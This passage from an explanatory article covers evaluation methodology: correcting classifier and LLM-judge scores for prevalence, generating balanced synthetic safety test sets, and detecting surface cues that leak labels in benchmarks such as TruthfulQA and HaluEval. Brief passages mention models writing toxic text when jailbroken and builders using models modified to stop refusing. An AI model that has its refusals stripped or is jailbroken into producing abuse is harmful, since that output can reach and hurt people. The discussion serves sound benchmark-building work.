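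*LLM-AR* (2025), for example, describes a system that helps investors by predicting from founders' traits which of them will succeed. Its precision was 59.5% on data in which 10% of founders succeeded, but the real success rate is 1.9%. Adjusting for the real rate lowers the odds that a founder it picks will succeed from 1.47 to 0.26, which is a precision of about 20%. The paper reports only the 59.5% and advises caution about real-world performance. A precision of 20% would still be useful, since it is more than ten times the success rate of founders picked at random.

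The same reasoning applies to a classifier that outputs probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), use the example of a medical study with equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A classifier trained on them acts as if half of all patients were ill. To correct this, multiply the probability of each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A message that such a classifier considers 90% likely to be harmful is only about 8% likely to be harmful if the real prevalence is 1%:

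(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 1.98 × 0.1) = 8.3%.

In an experiment with artificial data, a neural network trained on equal classes had an accuracy of 90.1% on a test set where one class made up 10% of the examples. Correcting its outputs for the new prevalence raised accuracy to 94.0%. The method can also estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled data. Here it estimated 14.7% instead of 10%, and correcting with that estimate raised accuracy to 93.6%.

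All these conversions assume label shift, in which only the mix of classes changes. As Saerens and colleagues put it, the builder must choose examples by their class alone. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rates within each class stay the same under label shift.

This also allows a builder to estimate prevalence from the share flagged, by solving the equation for y:

x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

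The company's filter flags 13.5% of messages, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, so the prevalence is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to correct judges' scores. In the paper's simulation, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The judge's raw score is too high when the tested model's true accuracy is below 75%, and too low when it is above 75%. The correction works even if the labelled set used to measure the judge's error rates has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the test set.

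That labelled set doesn't need equal classes either. Lee and colleagues find that an equal split gives wider confidence intervals than a split adapted to the judge's errors and to the share of answers it accepts. The best split also depends on the score. For the company's filter, a set with about 57% harmful messages gives the most precise estimate of balanced accuracy, while one with about 7%, close to the natural mix, gives the most precise estimate of accuracy at the real prevalence.

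The correction becomes unreliable when positives are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, an automatic judge wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false positive rate of 3.2%. If the judge labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs in a larger collection as similar, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which the study sets to zero. Because the 3.2% is based on only three errors, the true rate could plausibly be 1% or 8%, so small prevalence estimates are very uncertain.

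Correcting scores with one shared set of error rates can make a comparison worse when a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. J was much lower for Gemma's answers (0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53), and the correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error.

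Another correction, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large. Collot and colleagues also assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model compared, and list this as a limitation. Balancing the labelled set wouldn't solve the problem, because the judge's error rates differ between models as well as between classes.

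### Why written items can break the conversion

If a language model writes the items, those in each class may not resemble the messages of that class in real use, and there is evidence that generated items often differ from human ones. In the earlier example, 900 blunt insults raised the filter's measured true positive rate from 80% to 97%. At a prevalence of 5%, the higher rate gives a precision of 34%, when the real figure is 30%.

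Unrealistic benign items can distort the converted precision far more. Real benign messages include jokes between friends, quoted insults and news about violence. If a model asked for benign messages wrote mostly thank-you notes and questions about opening hours, the filter might flag only 1% of them instead of 10%, and the converted precision would be 81%. If the model wrote deliberately tricky messages and the filter flagged 30% of them, the converted precision would be only 12%. The formula is correct in all three cases, but you can't tell from the test set alone which precision is right.

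Medical tests have a similar problem with real patients, called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that a test developed on hospital patients suspected of having a disease typically detects a smaller share of cases when used for screening in primary care, and raises false alarms for a smaller share of healthy people. In a simulation where the whole population became healthier, so that prevalence fell, both rates varied by as much as 30%. A change in prevalence can therefore come with a change in the kind of case, even when no items are generated. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* treats error rates as comparable between studies only if the settings and patients are similar.

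A builder can reduce the error from generated messages by generating only the harmful ones, which are rare, and using real benign messages. The false positive rate is then realistic, and an error in the true positive rate changes precision by at most the same proportion. After launch, the company can read a random sample of the messages that the filter flags. This measures precision directly, with no need to convert from the test set's mix of labels, but it reveals nothing about the harmful messages that the filter missed.

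### Skewed examples in a judge's prompt

The mix of labels can affect a score through the judge as well as through the test set. Developers often show a judge a few solved examples first. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied the verdicts in these examples. A small model answered questions about videos from two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, saw four solved examples and then judged whether each answer was right.

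When three of the four examples had the verdict "yes", the measured accuracy was 82.2% on NExT-QA and 82.7% on MSVD-QA. These figures were 26.8 and 15.6 points higher than the average for sets with one or two "yes" verdicts. The opposite skew, with three "no" verdicts, caused no comparable fall. The researchers suggest that the judge is already biased towards "yes", so examples can increase that bias more easily than they can reduce it. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not measure the judge's internal preferences.

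To check that the extra acceptances were mistakes, two people labelled 200 answers from each benchmark, with another model settling their disagreements. The answers in this check were identical whatever examples the judge saw. On NExT-QA, the people accepted 56.5%:

| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted by the judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 |
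| 2 yes, 2 no (one set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.18 |

The values of J are calculated from the published counts. The evidence for a one-way effect is weak because each direction of skew was tested with only one set of examples, and the set with three "yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types. A separate test with a single example supports the upward effect, since scores were 5 to 7 points higher on average when the example's verdict was "yes". Larger judges and stronger skews towards "no" remain untested.

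Giving the judge equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples takes no extra work and seems to prevent the inflation, but it doesn't make this judge reliable. The judge was still wrong about 69 answers with one balanced set and 82 with the other. Its acceptance rate was within 2 points of the human one only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. With three "yes" examples, the judge had about the same J as with the worse balanced set, so it would shrink the difference between two video models about as much, but it would also score both far too high.

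## How does a language model write a test set with equal counts per class?

A company that wants 250 harmful and 250 benign messages would probably get a poor test if it simply asked a language model for them. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice questions from a basic prompt, the questions had a narrower vocabulary than human-written ones, and more of them were faulty. Test builders therefore plan the items first, then have the model write them, remove near-copies, check the labels, replace whatever they removed and shuffle the answers.

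### Planning the items

The company first has to write down what counts as harmful, including borderline cases such as an insult quoted in a complaint or a threat that is obviously a joke. Without a written rule, the generator and the people who check the labels may apply different standards.

In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, a language model writes a request that breaks one such rule, then a safe request on the same topic that complies with it. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), experts fill in a template that describes the context of use before the generator starts. The template is meant to prevent unrealistic and irrelevant items, and workers found the resulting examples more realistic than those from a baseline method.

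Borderline cases need their own quota, because a model asked for "a harmful message" may well write only obvious examples. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a training set for which GPT-4 wrote 6,400 difficult examples: 3,000 dangerous documents that look safe, 2,500 safe ones that look dangerous, and 900 boundary cases such as partly redacted files. A test set could include the same three kinds.

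The seed examples come next. These are a handful of real messages that show the generator the right length and tone. Seeds for the two classes should come from similar sources. For ToxiGen, the 2022 set of toxic and benign statements about minority groups, Hartvigsen and colleagues took benign seeds from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. A generator may then copy the difference in style as well as content, and the style can reveal the label.

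The last planning step is to list topics and styles, then combine every topic with every style for both classes. With five topics and five styles, writing ten messages per class for each of the 25 combinations gives 250 per class. If the generator chose its own topics, the harmful messages might be mostly about politics and the benign ones about cooking, and a filter could score well just by recognising the topic.

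In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale to produce training data for hate-speech detectors. They combine 2,285 descriptions of fictional speakers with 34 identity groups and a positive or negative attitude, which gives 155,380 possible requests for each of their eight generators. Yuan and colleagues instead draw attributes at random for each question. On maths questions, this raised their measure of vocabulary from 7.1 to 8.3, slightly above the human-written benchmark's 8.1. But it did not widen the range of skills tested, and a judge's score for correctness fell from 0.67 to 0.61, on a scale where the human-written benchmark scores 1.

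### Label first or text first?

The builder can choose a label and request a text to match, or let the generator write freely and label the text afterwards. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, describe these as the two extremes of clinical data generation. Label-first generation draws items from p(y) · p(x|y), and the builder sets p(y). Text-first generation draws them from p(x) · p(y|x), so the mix of classes depends on what the generator writes. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the same choice for images, where label-first generation is harder because it requires a specialised model. For text, the builder can state the label in the request.

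Label-first generation has a large advantage when a class is rare. If 5% of freely written messages are harmful, the company would need about 5,000 drafts to get 250 harmful ones. It would also have trouble finding them, because a judge that flags 95% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones would have a precision of only 50%. If the company instead requests harmful messages and 80% of the drafts are harmful, the same judge has a precision of 98.7%.

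Text-first generation is less likely to exaggerate the typical features of a class, because the generator isn't given a label to match. PersonaHate is a compromise. Its generators write a character's positive or negative view of a group, as requested. The requested attitude influences the mix of classes, but several judges then decide whether each text is labeled hate speech.

Examples of classes in the middle of a scale are especially hard to generate on request. *GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds training examples for models that assess AI tutors on four skills, such as noticing a student's mistake. The possible labels are "yes", "no" and "to some extent", and for noticing mistakes the most common label covers nearly 78% of the original data. Qwen3-14B wrote 500 "no" and 500 "to some extent" responses for each skill, and in one version the researchers kept only the responses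 that the same model later labeled as intended.

That worked for each skill separately. But the version that covered all four skills had 631 examples instead of 1,000, because the model rarely wrote a response that counted as "to some extent" on every skill. If all 500 "no" responses got through, only 131 of the "to some extent" responses did. Combining requirements lowers the success rate even when each is fairly easy to meet. With an independent 80% chance of success on each skill, a response would succeed on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

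### Removing copies and checking labels

Near-copies make a test set look larger than it is. If the 250 harmful messages are 50 messages, each in five slightly different wordings, and the filter treats all five the same, a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points instead of 2.5. To find near-copies, builders usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings.

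For PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues used this method on descriptions of speakers that GPT-4o had inferred from hateful posts. They dropped any description with a similarity of 0.9 or more to one already kept, which reduced the collection from 305,616 to 257,473. They then built the final set by repeatedly adding the description least similar to those already chosen. Random sampling would have favoured common types, such as generic political commentators.

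The label checks should catch items that don't belong to the requested class. Another model can do this cheaply, but Apartsin and Aperstein warn that if it has the same blind spots as the generator, it may confirm the generator's errors. Yuan and colleagues have the generator answer each of its own questions several times. If the most frequent answer differs from the recorded one, the generator compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one.

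They then checked 80 finished questions by hand and found six faulty ones (7.5%). Three had the wrong answer recorded, and three had no correct option. A separate judge model caught only three of the six and wrongly flagged two others. The sample is small, but it suggests that people should read at least some of the questions.

### Filling both quotas

If the checks pass 90% of the benign drafts and 60% of the harmful ones, the company needs about 278 benign drafts (250/0.9) and 417 harmful ones (250/0.6) to get an average of 250 of each. Each class would still fall short almost half the time. With 290 benign and 450 harmful drafts, the chance of a shortfall is about 2% per class. The company could also keep generating drafts until 250 of each have passed.

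Equal quotas don't make the two classes equally representative, because the checks have selected one of them much more strongly. Suppose that three models label each draft and the company keeps it if at least two of them give the requested label. If each model does so with probability q, independently of the others, the draft survives with probability 3q² − 2q³. Now suppose that half of the harmful drafts are blunt and half are veiled:

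| Harmful drafts | Chance that one model agrees (q) | Chance of survival | Share of drafts | Share of survivors | Caught by the company's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90% | 97% | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| Veiled | 30% | 22% | 50% | 18% | 65% |

About 59% of the drafts survive, close to the 60% assumed above. The filter would catch 80% of all the harmful drafts but nearly 90% of those that survive. Writing more drafts doesn't close this gap, because blunt and veiled messages keep surviving in the same proportions.

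Separate quotas of 125 blunt and 125 veiled messages would restore the mix, but filling them would take about 129 blunt drafts and 579 veiled ones. Someone should also read a sample of the rejected veiled drafts. Some may be benign and correctly rejected, but others may be harmful messages that all three models misjudged, and those would have been among the most useful items in the test.

The builder shuffles the answer options last, because removing items later could upset the balance again. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a generator might put the right answer in position B 40% of the time, and a tested model that always chose B would then score 40% instead of 25%. Putting each question's options in random order spreads the right answers roughly equally across the positions. To make the counts exactly equal, the builder can shuffle a list with the same number of As, Bs, Cs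 and Ds and assign one letter to each question as the position of its right answer.

### How ToxiGen was made

ToxiGen used an early version of most of these steps. Hartvigsen and colleagues prepared 26 collections of seeds, one toxic and one benign for each of 13 groups. They started each one with a few human-written sentences, had GPT-3 write more, and chose the best to add by hand. Each request listed five seeds chosen at random, and GPT-3 continued the list with a new statement.

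Every group has between 10,000 and 12,000 statements in each class, so mentioning a group doesn't predict the requested label. Datasets collected from the web often lack this balance. In one earlier collection, over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A classifier trained on such data may learn to flag any mention of the group.

The researchers produced 14,174 of the statements with a second method, ALICE, which makes items harder to classify. While GPT-3 writes a statement, a toxicity classifier scores the possible continuations, and ALICE favours those to which GPT-3 assigns high probability and which the classifier gets wrong. It steers text from toxic seeds towards a benign score and text from benign seeds towards a toxic one.

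Steering a text towards a benign score risks making the text itself benign. In a test with the same 125 prompts for both methods, people judged 67.7% of the statements generated from toxic seeds without ALICE to be toxic, compared with 40.3% of those generated with it.

For the human validation, three people rated each of 792 test statements for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, once as if an AI had written it and once as if a person had. The higher of the two ratings determined the class. A 3 meant the statement was ambiguous, and anything above 3 meant it was toxic. All three raters agreed on the class of 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. For 90.5% of the statements, most of the raters thought a person had written them.

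Hartvigsen and colleagues also had people rate a random sample of 8,960 training statements, about half of them from ALICE:

| | Ordinary method | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| From toxic seeds and judged toxic | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| From benign seeds and judged non-toxic | 90.0% | 93.2% |

ALICE has the higher share of toxic statements in this sample, the reverse of the smaller test. The two methods didn't necessarily start from the same prompts here, which may explain part of the difference. With either method, at least a third of the statements requested as toxic were not toxic according to the raters.

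### From requested to realised balance

Realised balance is the class counts after the label check. If a company orders 500 toxic and 500 benign messages and people judge 20% of the toxic ones to be benign, the set really has 400 toxic and 600 benign messages, so 50/50 has become 40/60. More generally, if a share a of the items written as toxic turn out benign and a share b of those written as benign turn out toxic, the realised prevalence of toxic items is

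(1 − a + b) / 2.

In ToxiGen's larger sample, about 38% of the statements generated from toxic seeds were not toxic, and at most 8% of those generated from non-toxic seeds were toxic. The 8% is an upper limit because it may include ambiguous statements. If half of the sample came from toxic seeds, about 35% of it was toxic.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report a similar figure in *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models*. They used the human-annotated part of ToxiGen, with 8,960 training and 940 test statements, and found that 40% were toxic. They excluded about 5% as ambiguous, which would raise the estimate from 35% to 37%. The changed labels therefore explain the whole drop from 50% to 40%, and would predict a slightly larger one. The difference between 37% and 40% could come from a different rule for converting ratings into labels, or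 from a sample with somewhat more toxic seeds.

The company can correct the labels and restore the balance, either by discarding 200 benign messages at random or by writing 200 more toxic ones that pass the check. Keeping the requested labels would be worse. If the filter catches 80% of toxic messages and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, its measured true positive rate would be

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%.

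Even a perfect filter would seem to miss a fifth of the toxic messages. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a classifier on the 8,960 rated statements and released its predictions for all of ToxiGen, so users don't have to rely on the requested labels.

The gap between requested and actual labels can be much smaller. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) describes 2,218 app reviews that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote because some emotions were scarce in the training data. Three of the researchers labelled 100 of these reviews. By majority vote, they agreed with 95.0% of the emotions the model had assigned, and the model had assigned 94.1% of the emotions they found. Better generators probably account for some of the improvement since 2022, but emotions in app reviews may also be easier to write on request than subtle toxicity.

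### When an item can belong to several categories

In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) built a set of about 2,300 unsafe texts to test Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers. Llama Guard also assigns texts to categories of harm, and no public test set used the same categories. Language models wrote each text to violate at least two or three of them. Three models then labelled the texts, and the researchers kept those where the labels from at least two models matched the intended categories. The paper names only three models in total, so the models that wrote the texts may also have labelled them.

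The categories have between 229 and 491 texts each. Exact balance is difficult because a text counts towards every category it violates, so adding one to a small category can also enlarge others. Each category is also skewed as a yes-or-no question. Only 10% to 21% of the texts violate it, so always answering "no" would be right 79% to 90% of the time. Praharaj and Kasundra sensibly report F1 instead of accuracy.

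Like SORRY-Bench, the set has no harmless items, so it can't measure false alarms. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.70 on this set and 0.42 on BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset. The two-of-three rule may have made the new set easier by removing ambiguous texts. The gap may also come from the difference in categories, and the two scores alone can't separate these explanations. The researchers caution that generated texts may lack the complexity and ambiguity of real harmful content.

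### Filling gaps in existing data

Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a generator for *MME-Safety* because the existing data had gaps. Their benchmark tests whether models that accept both images and text respond safely to harmful requests. It covers nine kinds of risk, with three levels for how well the image hides the harmful intent and three for how well the text does. The researchers screened two older benchmarks by hand, which left 559 usable image-text pairs. When they sorted the pairs by risk and level, those in which both parts looked harmless were scarce for politically sensitive content and absent for malware.

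To fill the gaps, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to develop ideas and templates, and designed further pairs by rule. Four people then checked all the pairs. Each combination of hiding levels makes up 10.6% to 11.4% of the final 3,801 pairs, close to an equal share of 11.1%. The kinds of risk are less even, with each making up 7.4% to 14.8%, or roughly 280 to 560 pairs. Shi and colleagues write that this distribution effectively eliminates bias from skew, but the largest kind of risk has twice the weight of the smallest in an overall average.

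Zhang and colleagues built PersonaHate for a similar reason. In HateXplain, an earlier collection of posts, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples and the ten least frequent for only 2.7%. The eight generators produced 791,000 usable texts, enough to balance the groups by discarding texts, and the researchers selected 67,000 for a balanced training set.

### When the generator refuses

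Most commercial language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, which is a problem when a test set needs harmful items. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the use of language models against online abuse, describes a 2024 study in which some models refused to write harmful text while others readily wrote highly toxic examples when prompted or jailbroken. According to the survey, these inconsistencies leave generated datasets skewed or incomplete, so people need to review them.

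Refusals are unlikely to be random. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models asked to rewrite hateful texts without the hate. For almost all the models, the refused texts were more toxic on average than the full collections they came from. Writing new test items is a different task, but a similar tendency there would remove the most severe cases first.

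Suppose a generator refuses 10% of requests for mild insults and 70% of requests for threats. If the company requests both equally often until it has 250 harmful messages, it will get about 188 insults and 62 threats. The set has equal numbers of harmful and benign messages, but threats make up only a quarter of the harmful class instead of half. As with veiled messages, a separate quota for each kind prevents this.

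A refusal can also end up in the set as an item. A reply such as "I can't help with that" would then have the label "harmful", and a good filter would be marked wrong for calling it harmless. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a multilingual collection of toxic texts and polite rewrites, trained a separate classifier to find and remove such replies.

Builders reduce refusals in several ways. PersonaHate prompts models for fictional monologues and uses eight generators, so the set depends less on any one model's safety training. Praharaj and Kasundra used openly available models that others had modified to stop them refusing.

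Even a model that writes toxic text on request may write it with too little variety. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) altered Llama 3 and Qwen models to write toxic versions of neutral texts. The models repeated a small set of insults, and systems trained on this data to remove toxicity did up to 30% worse on combined measures than systems trained on human data. In a test set, such repetition would let a filter score well by recognising a few words.

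Models can also comply but tone the content down. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which language models often removed the toxic expressions when asked to explain harmful posts. If a generator does the same with a requested threat, the result looks like a normal item, so the label check has to catch it because a search for refusals won't.

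## Can the answer be guessed although the counts are equal?

Equal counts make every label equally likely before anyone reads the item, but the wording can still reveal the label. A surface cue is a feature, such as length or an opening "No", that makes the label predictable without using the skill being tested. Balancing a set equalizes the class proportions, p(y), but doesn't change the distribution of items within each class, p(x|y), which includes these cues.

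TruthfulQA, for example, is a human-written benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer, so the counts are equal. But *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No" or "Nothing", compared with 6% of the false ones. An answer that opens this way therefore has a 25 / (25 + 6) = 81% chance of being true.

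Suppose a guesser sees both answers but not the question. If exactly one answer opens with a negation, the guesser picks it, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the openings of the two answers are independent, there are three cases:

| Which answer opens with a negation | How often | The guesser is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true one | 25% × 94% = 23.5% | Always |
| Only the false one | 6% × 75% = 4.5% | Never |
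| Both or neither | 72% | Half the time |

The guesser's accuracy is 23.5% + 36% = 59.5%. If the openings were not independent, the rows of the table would change but the accuracy would not, because it is always 50% plus half the difference between the two rates, or 50% + (25% − 6%) / 2. A single cue thus adds almost 10 points even though three quarters of the true answers lack it, and a classifier can combine many such cues.

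### Hiding part of the item

A partial-input test measures how much such cues together reveal about the label. The builder hides an essential part of each item, such as the question, trains a classifier on some of the items, and checks how well it predicts the labels of the rest. If the visible part contains no cues, the classifier should do no better than the majority-class baseline.

Researchers have often used this test on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the first. In SNLI, a well-known collection from 2015, the first sentences are photo captions and crowd workers wrote the second ones. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave several language models the same instructions and had them rewrite part of the collection, in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited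 Natural Language Inference*. The models wrote one sentence per label for each caption, so guessing would score 33%.

The researchers then trained classifiers that saw only the second sentence. They also checked 300 labels in each version by hand.

| Writer of the second sentences | Labels the researchers agreed with | Accuracy from single words | Accuracy of BERT, a small language model | Accuracy of BERT trained on the human-written version |
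|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 92.7% | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 80% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 85% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% | 88% |

GPT-4's version had the most accurate labels and the worst leak. Given a caption about two women hiking, GPT-4 wrote that two women are swimming in a pool, which is a valid contradiction. But it used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those in the training data, so the phrase alone nearly determines the label. Someone who checks items one at a time is unlikely to notice this.

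GPT-4's sentences also resembled the crowd workers'. For example, both tended to use general words such as "activity" in sentences that had to be true. A classifier trained only on human-written sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human-written ones (72%), perhaps because GPT-4 followed the same patterns more regularly.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, gives several reasons for caution. The researchers used a single prompt and did not filter the output, although most dataset builders filter theirs. SNLI's many writers could ask questions, and their instructions advised against reusing sentences. The language models saw one caption at a time, so they couldn't detect repetition across captions. Part of the gap between 72% and 96% may therefore come from the procedure. The generators also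 date from 2023, and newer ones may write differently.

### Does the tested model use the cue?

A high score on a partial-input test proves that a model could get many items right without the skill, but not that any tested model does so, because the classifier that found the cues is a different model and was given only part of each item.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. On SNLI, it scored 70% when trained and tested without the first sentence and 91% with it. They also chose 300 items that a simple classifier had answered correctly and edited the first sentence of each so that the right answer changed. A model that relied on the second sentence would mostly have kept its old answer and been wrong. The version of RoBERTa trained on both sentences got about 73% of the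 edited items right, so it was using the first sentence. It did worst, at 42%, on items edited from "possibly true" to "definitely true".

Editing by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replace an item's first sentence with one from another item chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that reads both should change its answer. In tests on ten datasets, reliance on cues depended mainly on the data. When GPT-3's prompt included more solved examples, its accuracy rose, but it changed its answer less often after the swap. A model can thus score higher on a leaky test set while paying less attention to the full item.

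A low score on a partial-input test has limits too, because hiding the question also hides any cue that depends on it. If the right answers repeat more words from the question than the wrong ones do, a tested model can use the overlap to guess, but a classifier that never sees the question can't detect it.

### TruthfulQA and HaluEval

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA usually had four or five false options per question. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that two simple tricks could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

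The first trick is to rule out any option that implies another. If one option is that a song is about smoking marijuana and another is that it is about drug use, the first can't be the only right answer. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, because the false options often resemble each other. Turner based the estimate on 256 questions and later noted that it is probably slightly too high. A program that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the tricks scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which was given the questions, scored 60% at its release.

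HaluEval was even easier to game. It tests whether a model can recognise hallucinated (made-up) answers, which a language model wrote. In the question-answering part, the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Turner's colleague Mark Kurzeja found that calling every answer of more than 27 characters false gives 93.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. The flaw has spread to another benchmark, HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval.

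TruthfulQA's creators responded with the current two-option version. They picked each false option by hand and tried to match it to the true one in format and length. They also argued that models had probably not used the old version's extra options to find the answer, because that should have raised scores on the old version, yet nearly all models scored higher on the new one. This is fairly weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 22% with the old set.

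Matching by hand worked for length, with averages of 9.4 words for true answers and 8.6 for false ones, but not for negation. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple statistical model six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it uses hedges such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the share of words that are not repeats

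The statistical model classified 68.9% of the answers correctly using only these features. Its accuracy dropped to 58.2% without the two negation features. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

Negation may be part of the subject, since many of the questions are about superstitions and myths, and the truth is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that the answers to a general test of truthfulness shouldn't be so easy to guess. A test builder could keep the subject and weaken the cue by adding questions where the misconception is a denial and the true answer is "yes".

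Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the options from half of the questions in the two-option version and tested it on the other half. It reached 83% with the questions hidden. Not all of that 83% comes from surface cues, because a language model may know that swallowed watermelon seeds pass through the body and don't grow in the stomach, and so pick the right option without seeing the question. The six features contain no such knowledge, so the 68.9% reached with them is better evidence of a flaw, although other surface features might raise that figure.

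### When only one class is generated

In HaluEval, the correct and false answers came from different sources, so an answer's source predicts its label. The same thing happens when a builder balances a skewed set by generating only examples of the rare class.

Suppose the company from the earlier sections adds 900 generated harmful messages to its 50 real ones and keeps its 950 real benign messages. Someone tests a program that detects model-written text but can't recognise harm. It flags 90% of generated messages and 5% of human ones. On average, it flags 812.5 of the 950 harmful messages and lets through 902.5 of the 950 benign ones. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, although it catches only 5% of the real harmful messages.

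The same effect has been measured in membership tests, which try to determine whether a given text was in a language model's training data. To evaluate these tests, researchers need texts that were in the data and texts that were not, and it is convenient to have a language model write the second kind. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) reports that using model-written texts lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.20. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.20 means that the tests usually rated the model-written texts as more likely to be training data than the real training data. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the AUC was 0.39. The pattern held for five generators and for four of the five tests.

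The flaw was easy to see here because the cue pointed to the wrong label. If the generated texts had been the positive class, the same scores would have given an AUC of 0.80 and the tests would have looked good. A company that generates only the harmful messages also makes generated texts the positive class, although the effect could be much larger or smaller for a content filter.

Answers from different sources can differ in more than length. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, pairs real research conclusions with false ones written by a model. Namjoo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.71 for telling the two apart by word count alone, and 0.82 using all six features.

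Multiple-choice tests may have the same problem when a model writes only wrong options. MMLU, which is based largely on human exams, has four options per question. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. More options should make guessing harder, but the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. If it could recognise all the added options, it would be choosing among the original four, and one would expect it to score about 39%, as it did on MMLU. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the similar scores don't prove that this happened.

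When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, without training it on them first, it scored 23%. That is more than twice the 10% expected from guessing, but low enough to suggest that cues in the options matter most for models that have trained on similar items. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, give a reason to expect the same of cues that a model wrote the text. Classifiers trained on model-written text tend to be more confident about such text. With only 200 queries per classifier, the researchers could tell whether it had trained on model-written text with an average accuracy of 87%. A filter trained on generated harmful messages may therefore have an unfair advantage on a test set made the same way.

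To make origin uninformative, the company would need the same share of generated messages in both classes, so it would have to generate 900 of its 950 benign messages too. It would then lose the realistic false positive rate that real benign messages provide. A compromise is to keep the real ones, add a few hundred generated benign messages as a control and report results for each source separately. If the filter flags generated benign messages much more often than real ones, it may be reacting to their origin, or the generator may have written trickier messages.

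### Removing the cues

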